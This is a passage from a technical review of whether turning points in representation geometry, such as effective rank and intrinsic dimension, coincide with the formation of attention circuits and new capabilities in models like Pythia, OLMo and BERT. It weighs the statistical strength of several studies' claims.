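Suppose that a run has 20 checkpoint intervals of equal width on a logarithmic scale, and that the geometric curve has three turning points. The researcher counts a circuit as aligned if it forms in the same interval as a turning point or in the one before or after. Each turning point then covers three intervals, and the three together cover up to nine. A circuit that formed at a random place would count as aligned 9 times in 20, or 45 per cent of the time. With four circuits that formed independently, the probability that at least two count as aligned is

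1 − 0.55⁴ − 4 × 0.45 × 0.55³ = 0.61.

Under this rule, at least two of a paper's four circuits would fall near a turning point by chance more than half the time. Only a match for all four would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

| What counts as a match | Intervals covered | One random circuit matches | At least two of four match | All four match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same interval or either neighbour | 9 | 45% | 61% | 4% |
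| Same interval, or turning point one interval earlier | 6 | 30% | 35% | 0.8% |
| Same interval only | 3 | 15% | 11% | 0.05% |
| Either neighbour, for either of two statistics | up to 18 | 90% | over 99% | 66% |

The last row assumes the researcher plots two statistics, each with three turning points, and accepts a match with either statistic. Adding one more curve makes a match almost certain.

The tolerance is also wider than it sounds. When steps 1 to 143,000 of a Pythia run are split into 20 equal logarithmic intervals, each interval ends at about 1.8 times the step where it began. Of two events in neighbouring intervals, the later can come at more than 3 times the step of the earlier, such as a trough at step 700 and a circuit that forms at step 2,200.

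The calculation treats every interval as equally likely, so it probably overstates the evidence for the hypothesis. Most known events in Pythia fall in the early part of the run. If the turning points and the circuits all lie within the same eight intervals, the three turning points can cover all eight, and every circuit will match. Circuits in one model are also not independent, because an induction head relies on an earlier head that copies information about the preceding token. Four circuits may therefore provide only two or three separate chances of a mismatch.

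### The effective rank of single heads

Xu's *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* measures induction heads and the effective rank of their outputs on the same checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The paper reports ten checkpoints per model but lists nine for Pythia and OLMo and eight for OLMoE. Each of the 2,000 synthetic input sequences has 256 tokens, with a random pair A B among filler tokens and a second A at the end, from which an induction head should attend back to the B. At each checkpoint, Xu records this attention and the effective rank of the head's output at the second A. This rank describes one head's contribution to the residual stream, so its turning points need not match those of the whole hidden representation.

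The table shows the strongest induction head of the finished Pythia 1B, which is in layer 4.

| Step | Effective rank of the head's output | Attention to the right token, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 512 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 10,000 | 35.6 | 150.7 |
| 143,000 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

Xu concludes that effective rank rises before the head crosses the threshold, by a factor of about 12 in tokens (step 256 to step 3,000). But the rise happened between steps 64 and 256, and the head crossed the threshold between steps 512 and 3,000, so the lead could be anything from a factor of 2 to a factor of 47. In a separate check in the same paper, the most selective head in Pythia 1B already gave the right token 125 times the baseline attention at step 1,000. If that was the same head, the lead is at most a factor of 16.

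The size of the lead also depends on which feature of the curve counts as the event. The head's effective rank halved between steps 256 and 512, then peaked at step 3,000, the checkpoint where the head first qualified. Someone who had chosen the peak in advance would have found no lead. Xu's general claim, that effective rank is elevated "at or before" the step when a head qualifies, would hold in either case.

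According to Xu, the claim holds for all ten heads in the final induction circuits of the three models. Induction heads formed one or two checkpoints after their rank rose, and attention-sink heads formed two to four checkpoints after. Previous-token heads showed no lag. The evidence from OLMoE is more limited because at least five of its heads already qualified at the first public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, so there are no earlier measurements that could show their rank rising first.

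### How common the rise is among other heads

A rise in effective rank helps predict which heads will become induction heads only if it is rarer among heads that never do. Pythia 1B has 128 heads. If 64 of them showed the rise, including the three in the final circuit, a head that showed it would have a 4.7 per cent chance of belonging to that circuit, compared with 2.3 per cent for a head picked at random. Xu lists the heads that became induction heads but doesn't report how many of the others showed the rise.

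The rise seems to be common, since it also occurs in heads that become attention sinks and in heads that briefly act as induction heads and then stop. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) ranks every head by how much effective rank it accumulates over training. In the 1B models, general-purpose heads in the first two layers rank above the induction heads. Heads in Pythia's first layer also start with an effective rank of about 60 at random initialisation and collapse to between 2 and 30, so a ranking by the size of the change would pick them out too. Xu therefore treats the statistic as a sign that a head is specialising, and uses attention patterns to determine what it specialises in.

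The signal is more specific in a small model with an engineered task. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories mixed with questions that required it to retrieve a code word. In one run, four of the 128 heads stood out by their effective rank around step 800, when the model learned the task. Removing these heads at step 4,000 cut accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20, while removing four random heads from the same layer left it unchanged. The model used a different set of heads in each of six runs with different seeds, and the same computation found the right set each time. The experiment therefore meets two requirements of the test, comparison heads and repeated seeds. In the run shown in detail, however, the heads did not stand out before the model learned the task.

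In larger models, even choosing the comparison heads is difficult. Xu estimated a noise level by measuring attention to randomly chosen positions, and found 33 heads in the fully trained Pythia 1B above its 99th percentile, where chance would put only one or two. About a quarter of the heads therefore show some induction behaviour, although only three pass the 50-fold threshold. A comparison group of "all other heads" would include many that show some induction behaviour too.

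*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) comes closer to a fair test of whether the geometry or the circuit changes first, because it fixed its questions before collecting the data. It followed Pythia 160M and 410M through 22 checkpoints and computed, from each head's weights alone, how strongly the head uses the rotation by which Pythia encodes position. On this measure, the future previous-token head ranked in the bottom 4 per cent of heads at step 512 and in the top 10 per cent at step 1,000. Between the same two checkpoints, its attention to the previous token rose from 0.37 to 0.95 in both models. The paper reports that neither change came first at this resolution, and that the weights did not reliably identify the future head beforehand. The measure concerns the geometry of weights, not hidden representations, but the result is what one would expect if a circuit and its geometric signature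 form together.

### Which heads make up the circuit

Xu tracked the ten heads backwards from the end of training, which leaves out heads that dropped out along the way. Xu also screened every head separately at each checkpoint. Of the heads that were in the circuit either at formation or at the end of training, only 33% were in it at both points in Pythia and OLMo, and 29% in OLMoE. The overlap was low in OLMo because heads joined late. In the other two models, some of the strongest early heads also lost the pattern, such as an OLMoE head whose attention to the right token fell from 165 times the baseline to 3 times. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes similar behaviour in another model, where many heads peaked early in matching repeated text and then decayed.

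To test whether the discarded heads still mattered, Xu removed them and measured accuracy on the synthetic sequences. In Pythia, removing the heads that would later lose the pattern lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points at formation. Removing them at the end had no measurable effect, because by then they had become attention sinks. In OLMoE, one head's induction attention had fallen from 156 times the baseline to the baseline, yet removing it at the end still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large drop given that the intact models score only about 4 to 5 per cent. That head had switched to attending to earlier copies of the current token, which is a step in the same computation.

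The function therefore appears early and persists while the heads that perform it change. When testing for alignment with turning points in the geometry, the step at which the function appears is a safer reference than the step at which any one head forms, and researchers should state which they use. If effective rank reaches a turning point while heads are being replaced but accuracy on repeated text stays level, the model may have reorganised without learning anything new.

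### Induction heads and attention sinks

In the two models trained on DCLM, a large collection of web text, Xu finds that attention sinks form after 10 to 20 times as many tokens as induction circuits. OLMo had three induction heads after 23 billion tokens, and half of its heads were sinks after 264 billion. OLMoE reached the same points after 20 billion and 419 billion tokens. Once a head became a sink it stayed one, and no head in the first two layers became a sink at any checkpoint in any of the three models.

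The table compares a milestone of three induction heads with a sink milestone of half of all heads. Each entry is the number of tokens at the sink milestone divided by the number at the induction milestone. Xu also gives the checkpoints for other sink milestones, so readers can recalculate the gap.

| Share of heads that are sinks | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 11.5 | 2 |
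| 30% | 13 | 11.5 | 5 |
| 50% | 48 | 11.5 | 21 |
| 70% | not reached | 11.5 | 84 |

In OLMo the gap between induction heads and sinks is the same for every milestone, because the share of sinks jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between two neighbouring checkpoints. In OLMoE the gap depends almost entirely on the milestone, and the first sinks and the induction heads were both already present at the first public checkpoint. The paper also mentions a first sink head in OLMo after 10 billion tokens, although its count of sinks stays at zero until after 52 billion. The evidence supports the view that most sinks come long after the induction circuit in these models, but it does not show this for the first sink.

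OLMo's jump may also be less sharp than it looks, because the two checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart and the transition could have taken most of that time. Each model comes from a single run, so a second seed might shift either event.

The separation matters because sinks affect geometry more directly. Massive activations at sink tokens can lower the effective rank of any sample that mixes them with ordinary tokens. If the effective rank in OLMo reached a turning point near 264 billion training tokens, the researcher would have to exclude the sink tokens from the sample before looking for another explanation.

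### Syntactic attention in BERT

The best-developed case of a turning point near a new circuit comes from BERT, which learns by filling in masked words instead of predicting the next one. Chen and colleagues trained the standard model, with 12 layers and 768 coordinates per vector, from three random seeds. They studied attention heads that link a word to its syntactic neighbours, such as a verb to its object. For each sentence, they derived a grammatical tree from the attention weights and scored how many words it attached to the correct parent.

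This score shot up within a brief window, at a consistent point in every run. Chen and colleagues call this break the structure onset. A second break, the capabilities onset, followed in the model's ability to prefer grammatical sentences over slightly altered ungrammatical ones. Both occurred during a steep drop in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The learning-rate warm-up had ended at step 10,000, so its end is unlikely to have triggered them. The changes were still abrupt when Chen and colleagues plotted the curves against the norm of the weights instead of the training step.

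TwoNN's estimate of intrinsic dimension fell for most of training, and fell steeply just before the structure onset, when the syntactic heads appeared. It then rose until around the second onset, when the grammatical ability appeared, and declined again afterwards. Chen and colleagues interpret the rise as a short phase in which the model memorises information quickly.

A coincidence like this is less likely by chance than the ones in Pythia. The loss drop covers about 3 per cent of the 300,000 steps that Chen and colleagues analysed, or about 7 per cent on a logarithmic scale that starts at step 1,000. But much of the network changes at once during a steep drop in the loss, and any statistic might bend there. Because the onsets came at about the same step in all three runs, comparing the seeds cannot show whether the dimension follows the heads or the loss drop as a whole.

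To test whether the syntactic heads matter, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised attention between syntactically linked words. When they applied the penalty throughout training, neither onset appeared clearly. After 100,000 steps, accuracy on the grammatical sentence pairs was 0.67, against 0.74 for the ordinary model, and the loss was 2.02 instead of 1.77. Rewarding syntactic attention gave an even worse loss, 2.39, but left grammatical accuracy at 0.74, which suggests that a general decline in quality does not explain the lower accuracy under the penalty.

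Lifting the penalty after a few thousand steps made the syntactic heads appear sooner and more strongly, while lifting it much later delayed and weakened them until the spike disappeared. The experiment could therefore make the circuit form earlier or later, as the alignment test requires. This supports the claim that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention during learning. However, the TwoNN curve in the main text comes from the ordinary runs, so the experiment does not support the claim that syntactic attention raises the intrinsic dimension. Plotting TwoNN for the runs with early, late and no release of the penalty would test this second claim.

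Across seeds, however, the strength of syntactic attention did not correlate with ability. Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss, 1.75, than never suppressing it. With the penalty on, the loss also showed an earlier break at around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. So a bend in a curve does not necessarily mean that the circuit a researcher is looking for has formed.

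### A timeline for Pythia

No single study has dated all the events in one Pythia model, but the models share a training recipe, so findings from different studies can be compared by training step. The models differ in size, and some of the runs are retrainings, so differences of a few hundred steps between rows mean little.

| Steps | Event | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 to 256 | effective rank reaches its minimum | 160M, 410M, 2.8B | Billa |
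| 512 to 1,000 | previous-token heads form | 160M, 410M | *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* |
| about 1,000 | induction heads appear | seven sizes | *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* |
| 1,400 to 1,500 | example of an induction-head formation window | small retrained models | Chen, Luo and Pan |
| 1,430 | learning-rate warm-up ends | all | He and colleagues |
| 512 to 3,000 | first attention sinks appear | 1B | Xu |
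| about 16,000 | function-vector heads appear | seven sizes | *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* |
| by 38,000 | 46% of heads are sinks | 1B | Xu |
| 100,000 to 143,000 | effective rank on Pile text falls by 7% | 2.8B | Billa |

Two rows come from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which compared eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They strengthened gradually from about step 16,000 to the end of training, whereas induction heads strengthened sharply and then levelled off or weakened slightly.

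In the 160M and 410M models, the two sizes for which both measurements exist, effective rank reaches its minimum before induction heads form. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* found no head attending to previous tokens above chance up to about 0.5 billion tokens (step 256), and by then effective rank had already reached its minimum on all of Billa's probe sets. Induction heads therefore cannot have caused the collapse, although they form during the expansion that follows it. The minimum also comes more than a thousand steps before the end of the learning-rate warm-up.

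The end of warm-up and the formation of induction heads are harder to separate. In Pythia 1B, at least one head qualified as an induction head by step 1,000, about 430 steps before warm-up ended, so induction heads can form before the learning rate peaks. But in the small retrained models, induction heads formed between steps 1,400 and 1,500, and warm-up ended in the same window. Training the same model once with a 500-step warm-up and once with a 3,000-step warm-up would show which of the two events a nearby turning point moves with.

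We cannot tell whether the first sinks in Pythia 1B formed before or after the first induction heads, because Xu has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000. Most of the sinks formed much later. The first ones appeared in the middle and later layers, so measuring only one layer could miss the change for thousands of steps. The seven-per-cent fall in effective rank on Pile text came after the formation of every circuit in the table, and overlaps only with the slow accumulation of sinks and function-vector heads.

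Whether a turning point coincides with the formation of a circuit can depend on the text used to measure the representations. In Pythia 2.8B, effective rank on Billa's logical-deduction prompts peaks at about step 1,000, just as induction heads appear, but on Pile text it peaks roughly 100,000 steps later. A researcher who chose the prompts after seeing both curves could report either result.

Some geometric changes do not coincide with the formation of any known circuit. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) took Pythia models trained from different seeds and measured, at 29 checkpoints, how much better the individual coordinates of two models match than randomly rotated coordinates would. This advantage grew most after about step 30,000, long after induction heads had formed, and continued to grow until the end of the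 run.

### Moving the circuit to see whether the geometry follows

Because Pythia's data order and settings are public, researchers can change when induction heads form without changing the learning-rate schedule. Chen, Luo and Pan did this in models of 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated which training sequences contributed most to an induction head, then retrained the models with up to 10 per cent of the sequences removed or repeated. Removing the influential sequences delayed or suppressed the heads during the window, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random sequences had almost no effect.

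The affected models eventually reached similar induction scores, so the intervention mainly changed the timing. The influential sequences were often highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX or apparent garbage, and they were spread evenly through the data. Even when Chen, Luo and Pan masked 95 per cent of the sequences in the window, the heads continued to develop. They conclude that the heads develop steadily as the model sees more suitable text, rather than depending on a few special examples.

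To settle the question about effective rank, the researcher could use the same design and run a fixed probe set through the delayed, accelerated and unmodified models every 100 steps. If the turning point moved with the heads in both directions, the learning-rate schedule could not explain it, since every run uses the same schedule. If the turning point did not move, the two events would be separate, even if they occur close together in an ordinary run. Repetitive training text might also change the geometry directly, so the runs with random sequences removed or repeated would not be a complete control. To test for this, the researcher could add repetitive text after the heads have formed and check whether effective rank still changes.

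Another option is to train models in which the circuit barely forms. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 12 of 128 heads scored above 80 per cent on a test of matching repeated text under ordinary training, but only one did under a modified procedure, HAPAX. If effective rank followed the same course under both procedures, induction heads would be very unlikely to cause its turning points.

An experiment can also block the geometric change and check whether the circuit still forms. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* did this for its weight statistic in two-layer models that had to learn induction, with five seeds per condition. Suppressing the rotational part of the weights delayed the circuit by a factor of about 1.4, and the model then built a previous-token head that didn't use the rotational part. Forcing the attention weights to be symmetric, in models that encode position differently,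 delayed the circuit from step 600 to about step 1,740. No constraint prevented the circuit from forming. The signature therefore accompanies the circuit in ordinary training but isn't necessary for it, and the same could be true of a rise in effective rank. Training a small Pythia model with a penalty that holds effective rank down between steps 256 and 2,000 would show whether induction heads still form and, if so, how much later.

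## Do turning points coincide with new capabilities?

Whether geometric turning points coincide with new capabilities is a more practical question for developers, who care more about what a model can do than about which attention heads form. Papers make claims of very different strength about this, sometimes using the word "track" for all of them. One claim is that a statistic changes direction at about the same time as the model learns a task. Another is that it changes earlier, which would give developers a warning. The strongest is that the geometry can be used to predict which capability the model will learn next.

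Closely spaced checkpoints can show that a turning point in anisotropy, dimensionality or norm coincides with a new capability, although the match may be due to chance. Showing that the turning point gives early warning of the capability also requires runs or tasks in which the capability never appears, because a change that happens in every run will precede anything the model learns later. To show that a statistic predicts when capabilities appear, a researcher has to rank several capabilities by the statistic and compare the ranking with the order in which the model acquires them.

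### Phrases first, trivia later

Li and colleagues make the best-known case that the changes coincide. For five Pythia models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, they plotted the spectral decay exponent beside a memorisation score. The score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that the language model and an ∞-gram model give to the same answers. To predict the next token, the ∞-gram model finds the longest stretch of preceding tokens that occurs in the training corpus and counts what came next. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, that stretch was five tokens or shorter in 89 per cent of cases, so the ∞-gram model mostly reflects short phrases.

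The memorisation score rose during the expansion phase, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly during compression. Accuracy on SciQ, the multiple-choice science test, improved throughout both phases. TriviaQA accuracy rose suddenly at about the time the memorisation score levelled off, so most of its improvement came during compression. Li and colleagues infer that the model learns short-range statistics while effective rank grows, and that it learns to use longer contexts while effective rank falls. They call their findings "primarily correlational".

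The SciQ curve improves during both phases, so it doesn't support a link to a particular turning point. The sudden rise on TriviaQA may be partly due to scoring. If Li and colleagues required the whole answer to match, as is usual for this test, gradual progress would look abrupt. For a three-token answer, increasing the chance of getting each token right from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the chance of a fully correct answer from 0.03 to 0.51. SciQ only requires the model to rank the right option above three others.

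TriviaQA questions are also short, so answering them may take only more exposure to the facts, not long-range context. Because there are only two long phases, any skill that takes a lot of training will tend to appear in the compression phase, whatever causes it.

An experiment that changed the training data provides slightly stronger evidence. *Logic Before Language* reports that the early training on formal derivations, which lowered effective rank, also helped the model acquire skills. The model's activations differed most from the ordinary model's in the middle layers. The early training affected both geometry and skill, but possibly through separate mechanisms.

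### The change near step 1,000

The coincidence is clearer early in Pythia's training. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* used TwoNN to measure the intrinsic dimension of last-token vectors in Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The main probe set consisted of 17-word sentences built from a fixed template with 12 slots, each filled from its own list of 50 words.

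In all three models, the intrinsic dimension fell sharply before step 1,000, and scores on language and reasoning benchmarks began to rise at about the same step. The dimension behaved similarly on text from the Pile. Studies starting at step 512 or later had left open whether intrinsic dimension collapses early in Pythia, as effective rank does, and these results show that it does.

However, induction heads also appear around that point, at about step 1,000. Previous-token heads form shortly before them, and the learning rate peaks at step 1,430. The public checkpoints on either side are at steps 512 and 2,000, too far apart to show which change came first. The paper found the same change in geometry with a linear measure of dimension and on sentences with shuffled words. Since the turning point appears even on meaningless text, it is not enough by itself to show that the model has begun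 to understand language.

The same paper also compared sentences containing 12 free word choices with sentences containing only three, in which some word choices depended on others. When the sentences were coherent, those with 12 free choices had a higher intrinsic dimension, and the gap settled at about 25. When the words were shuffled, the gap nearly closed at around step 1,000. The linear measure showed no such change. Since shuffling changes only the order of the words, the model must have begun to treat word order differently at about this time.

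The paper takes this as a sign that the model has started to extract meaning. A simpler possibility is that it has started to use neighbouring tokens, which would fit the formation of previous-token heads between steps 512 and 1,000. The evidence for either explanation is that the changes happen together.

### Brain recordings as a yardstick

The relationship is less tidy in longer runs. Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025), in *Triple Phase Transitions*, used brain scans of six people watching 8.3 hours of films and television dramas. They fed written descriptions of the scenes to language model checkpoints and fitted a linear map from the models' MLP activations to activity at each point in the brain. Brain-encoding fit is the correlation between predicted and measured activity on held-out scans, about a quarter of the total.

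The three main models, each with about 7 billion parameters, were OLMo 2, the July 2024 version of OLMo, and LLM-jp, which was trained on Japanese and English text. The researchers used 18 to 28 checkpoints per model. They scored these on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, which covers many subjects, and estimated intrinsic dimension with Gride.

| Training tokens | Benchmark accuracy | Brain-encoding fit | Intrinsic dimension, OLMo 2 |
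|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 to 10 billion | surges | surges | follows brain-encoding fit |
| about 10 to 300 billion | stagnates | falls | follows brain-encoding fit |
| beyond about 300 billion | rises sharply | rises slightly | no longer matches it closely |

Intrinsic dimension in OLMo 2 stopped rising and began to fall roughly when benchmark scores stopped improving. But intrinsic dimension and brain-encoding fit diverged during the sharp rise in the last stage, when the models learned to solve the tasks. Nakagi and colleagues conclude that dimension alone does not capture all the changes in the activations.

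The first surge in accuracy may not reflect much knowledge. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one, so a model that cannot keep to the answer format scores close to zero. A model that has learned only to reply with a valid letter would score about 25 per cent on a four-option test. Nakagi and colleagues describe this stage as the point where models begin to follow instructions.

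They also chose to show the layer of each model that changed most between checkpoints, but they report similar patterns in the surrounding layers. Apart from LLM-jp, these models have no public checkpoints from the first billion tokens, so the study cannot show whether an early collapse came before the first surge.

### Grokking and the runs that fail

Unlike the studies of Pythia and OLMo, experiments on grokking include runs in which the model failed to learn. In grokking, a model fits its training examples almost perfectly but starts to answer unseen examples correctly only after much more training.

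*Less is More* (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 197. The training set contained between 10 and 50 per cent of all possible sums, with five random seeds for each share, and the rest served as validation data. To measure local dimension, the researchers applied TwoNN to each sampled vector and its 64 nearest neighbours, then averaged the results.

Training accuracy quickly came close to 100 per cent in every run, and local dimension rose during the first few thousand steps. In the runs that grokked, the dimension then fell, starting when validation accuracy began to rise. When trained on only 10 or 15 per cent of the sums, the model did not generalise within the 60,000 steps shown, and the dimension stayed almost flat after its initial rise. The fall therefore occurred only in runs that generalised, even though the researchers computed the dimension from training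 examples alone.

The paper describes this as predicting grokking, but the two changes happen together in its plots. It uses "predicting" to mean predicting results on unseen examples, rather than at a later time. The runs that failed to grok also had less training data, which might affect the geometry directly. A cleaner comparison would fix the share of data used for training at a level where some seeds grok and others don't.

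The result is also hard to extend to pretraining, which uses most of the text only once or a few times, so the long delay between fitting and generalising may not arise in the same form. A developer can also measure the loss on held-out text with little compute.

### No consistent direction in fine-tuning

*Less is More* suggests that a fall in local dimension tends to accompany better performance, while a rise can indicate memorisation. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT to recognise emotions in dialogue, local dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one pass through the data, then rose to about 8. Validation loss rose sharply after the first pass, a sign of overfitting.

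Other fine-tuning studies do not support the rule. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B on eight datasets and measured intrinsic dimension after each of 15 epochs. The dimension sometimes fell at first but generally rose later. Validation accuracy did not reliably rise or fall with it, and large gains in accuracy sometimes came with a drop in dimension. An earlier study they cite found that higher intrinsic dimension went with better validation performance on question answering.

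Differences in method may account for some of this. *Less is More* measures small neighbourhoods of vectors from many token positions, while Janapati and Ji apply TwoNN to the last-token vectors of 5,000 examples.

Effective rank doesn't track capability consistently either. Li and colleagues found that it rose while a Llama-based model learned to follow instructions from examples, and fell while the model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model had improved on competition mathematics when allowed 16 attempts per problem but had got worse when allowed 256, so the fall in effective rank accompanied a gain on one measure and a loss on the other.

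### Eight tasks and 120 emergence events

Billa tested whether geometry changes before behaviour by training small transformers on tasks chosen in advance. The first version of the preprint used five models with 405,000 to 85 million parameters. Each model learned eight tasks at once: copying digits, reversing them, comparing two numbers, judging whether a string of bits has an even or odd sum, adding, finding remainders, sorting, and multiplying. Each task had three difficulty levels. Multiplication, for example, ranged from one-digit to two-digit numbers.

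Eight tasks at three levels in five models give 120 emergence events. Billa dates each event to the first step at which accuracy rose above 10 per cent and stayed there for five checkpoints in a row. Because the levels of one task are closely related, Billa counts only about 40 of the events as independent.

For some tasks, guessing scores above 10 per cent. The even-or-odd task has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Remainders at the easiest level use the divisors 2, 3, 5 and 7, so guessing among the possible remainders gives about 29 per cent on average. That may be why this task "emerged" at step 200 in all five models. These events probably mark when the model learned the answer format.

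The later version adds a model of 151 million parameters and requires 50 per cent accuracy for three checkpoints. The table gives the dates for the smallest model at the middle difficulty level.

| Task | First version (above 10%, five checkpoints) | Later version (at least 50%, three checkpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | step 200 | step 700 |
| Comparing | 400 | 400 |
| Addition | 6,000 | 5,700 |
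| Remainders | 8,000 | 6,500 |
| Sorting | 9,000 | 1,100 |
| Multiplication | 19,000 | 6,900 |

The stricter criterion gives earlier dates for the last four tasks, which should never happen for the same run. The two versions list the same training settings for this model, so the runs or the evaluation must have changed in some other way. Sorting also moved from the hard tasks to the easy ones. The exact rates below are therefore less certain than the general pattern.

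### The local learning coefficient

Billa compared effective rank with several other measures, including one that some researchers use to follow the stages of learning. The local learning coefficient describes how the loss changes around the current weights. Take all the weight settings near the current one whose loss is at most ε higher, and let V(ε) be their volume. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

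V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second weight can move freely and the low-loss region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. A smaller λ means that the weights can move more without harming the model, which researchers interpret as a simpler solution.

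The volume cannot be calculated directly for a model with hundreds of thousands of weights, so Billa estimated it by taking 500 small noisy steps around each checkpoint and averaging how much the loss rose over the last 400. A penalty kept the weights close to their starting point. Five repeats at each of three checkpoints varied by less than 5 per cent, so noise in the estimate is unlikely to explain a negative result.

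Billa computed the coefficient only for the smallest model, where it came before the behavioural change in none of the 24 combinations of task and level. According to the later version, the coefficient peaked at about step 400 and then declined continuously, so it had no distinct event that could be dated. The test compares the dates of events, so it cannot detect a lead in a measure that changes gradually. The result therefore does not show that the coefficient carries no information about learning. Billa also cites earlier studies in which the coefficient changed at the same time as behaviour.

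### What a lead of 100 per cent means

Effective rank looked like a much better early indicator. On hard tasks, it changed before behaviour did in 75 to 100 per cent of cases in the first version, depending on model size, and in 100 per cent of cases at every size in the later version. On easy tasks, it did not change first in the larger models, because they learned those tasks during the collapse.

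Those rates are less impressive than they seem. In the later version, effective rank collapsed within the first 200 to 1,000 steps on every task in every model, and Billa classified tasks as hard because they took thousands of steps to learn, so the collapse would always come before learning on a hard task. Two other measures, the sharpest curvature of the loss and the diversity of the gradients, also changed before the smallest model learned the task in all eight hard cases, but Billa prefers effective rank because the other two were much noisier.

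The smallest model went through the same collapse as the others but never reached 50 per cent on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers. The collapse therefore does not mean that a model will learn a task.

The time between the collapse and the new skill also shrinks as models grow. The smallest model learned remainders at the middle level at step 6,500, and the largest at step 3,500. For multiplication, the step fell from 6,900 to 3,400.

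Billa offers a second kind of evidence that internal changes precede new capabilities. At the last checkpoint before a model acquired a task, a small classifier trained on the hidden representations identified the correct output token 70 to 99 per cent of the time, while the model scored at most about 50 per cent. However, the classifier was scored on individual tokens and the model on whole answers. In the smallest model, the classifier scored 75 per cent on addition. If answers have two or three digits and the errors are independent, the classifier would get 42 to 56 per cent of whole answers right, about the same as the model's 43 per cent.

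The gap is harder to dismiss for remainders, because most of the answers have one digit. In the smallest model, the classifier reached 0.79 and the model itself reached 0.46. At least on that task, the hidden representations may therefore contain information about the answer before the model uses it. This evidence doesn't depend on a turning point in effective rank.

### Which task comes next

The lowest effective rank reached on each task correlated with the order in which the tasks emerged, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in the first version. Most of this correlation came from the difference between easy and hard tasks. For pairs of easy tasks, effective rank gave the right order only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

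Ties are a more likely explanation for a result so far below chance than a reversed relationship. Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the easy tasks emerged within a few hundred steps. In the 85-million-parameter model, 10 of the 12 combinations of copying, reversing, comparing and even-or-odd judgement emerged at step 200. If ties counted as failures, no method could have scored well. The later version reports that predictions within each group were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, while 93 per cent of comparisons between an easy and a hard task were correct.

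The lowest effective rank also put only 26 per cent of task pairs in the right order when models of different sizes learned the two tasks in different orders. In the first version, for example, the smallest model learned two-digit addition at step 6,000 and remainders at the middle level at step 8,000. The next larger model learned remainders first, at step 6,000, and addition at step 8,500. If the lowest effective rank puts the tasks in the same order in both models, it must be wrong for one of them.

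Billa tested 13 geometric measures in the first version, and none changed before behaviour did in more than 69 per cent of cases across all model sizes. Telling easy tasks from hard ones has some value, but a developer could probably do that from the loss on each task early in training. A study would have to compare predictions from geometry with predictions from early loss to show that the geometry adds something.

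### From algorithmic tasks to Pythia

In the first version, Billa found that the lead did not carry over to Pythia. Effective rank collapsed early on all seven probe sets, with no task-specific lead. Arithmetic performance changed near step 65,000, but effective rank on the arithmetic prompts showed no distinct signal there.

Billa attributes the negative result to the seven benchmarks being easy for models of 410 million parameters and more, which learn them too early for any gap to appear. This explanation fits the small transformers but not arithmetic, which changed almost halfway through the run, late enough that a lead should have been visible.

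Another possible explanation is the training data. In the small transformers, each task made up about an eighth of the training examples, so a change on one task could reshape a large part of the representation. Pythia learns from general text, where examples of any one of these skills are rare. The Pythia prompts may also differ from the text from which the model learned the skill.

The method could also have missed a change in geometry that came long before the change in capability. To test whether geometry changed first, the first version computed the change between consecutive checkpoints in both curves, then looked for the strongest correlation between the two series at offsets of up to 20 checkpoints. On the evenly spaced part of Pythia's run, 20 checkpoints cover 20,000 steps, so the method could not have linked an early collapse to a change at step 65,000.

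The later version also defines behaviour differently. It dates acquisition on Pythia by the probability of the correct answer, because accuracy is not always well defined on those benchmarks. In the small transformers, this probability crossed its halfway point 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50 per cent. Dating behaviour so much earlier could remove a lead that would have appeared with accuracy.

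Small probe sets may be another reason. The table gives the standard error at 50 per cent accuracy for each of the six skill tests.

| Probe set | Prompts | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new labels from examples | 16 | 12.5 points |
| Logical deduction from stated premises | 26 | 9.8 |
| Word analogies | 30 | 9.1 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 36 | 8.3 |
| Factual recall | 51 | 7.0 |
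| Arithmetic | 200 | 3.5 |

With 16 prompts, a single answer changes accuracy by 6 points, and a real improvement of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint cancels some of the error in comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints, but accuracy still changes in steps of 6 points. A few dozen prompts also give an unstable estimate of the covariance spectrum.

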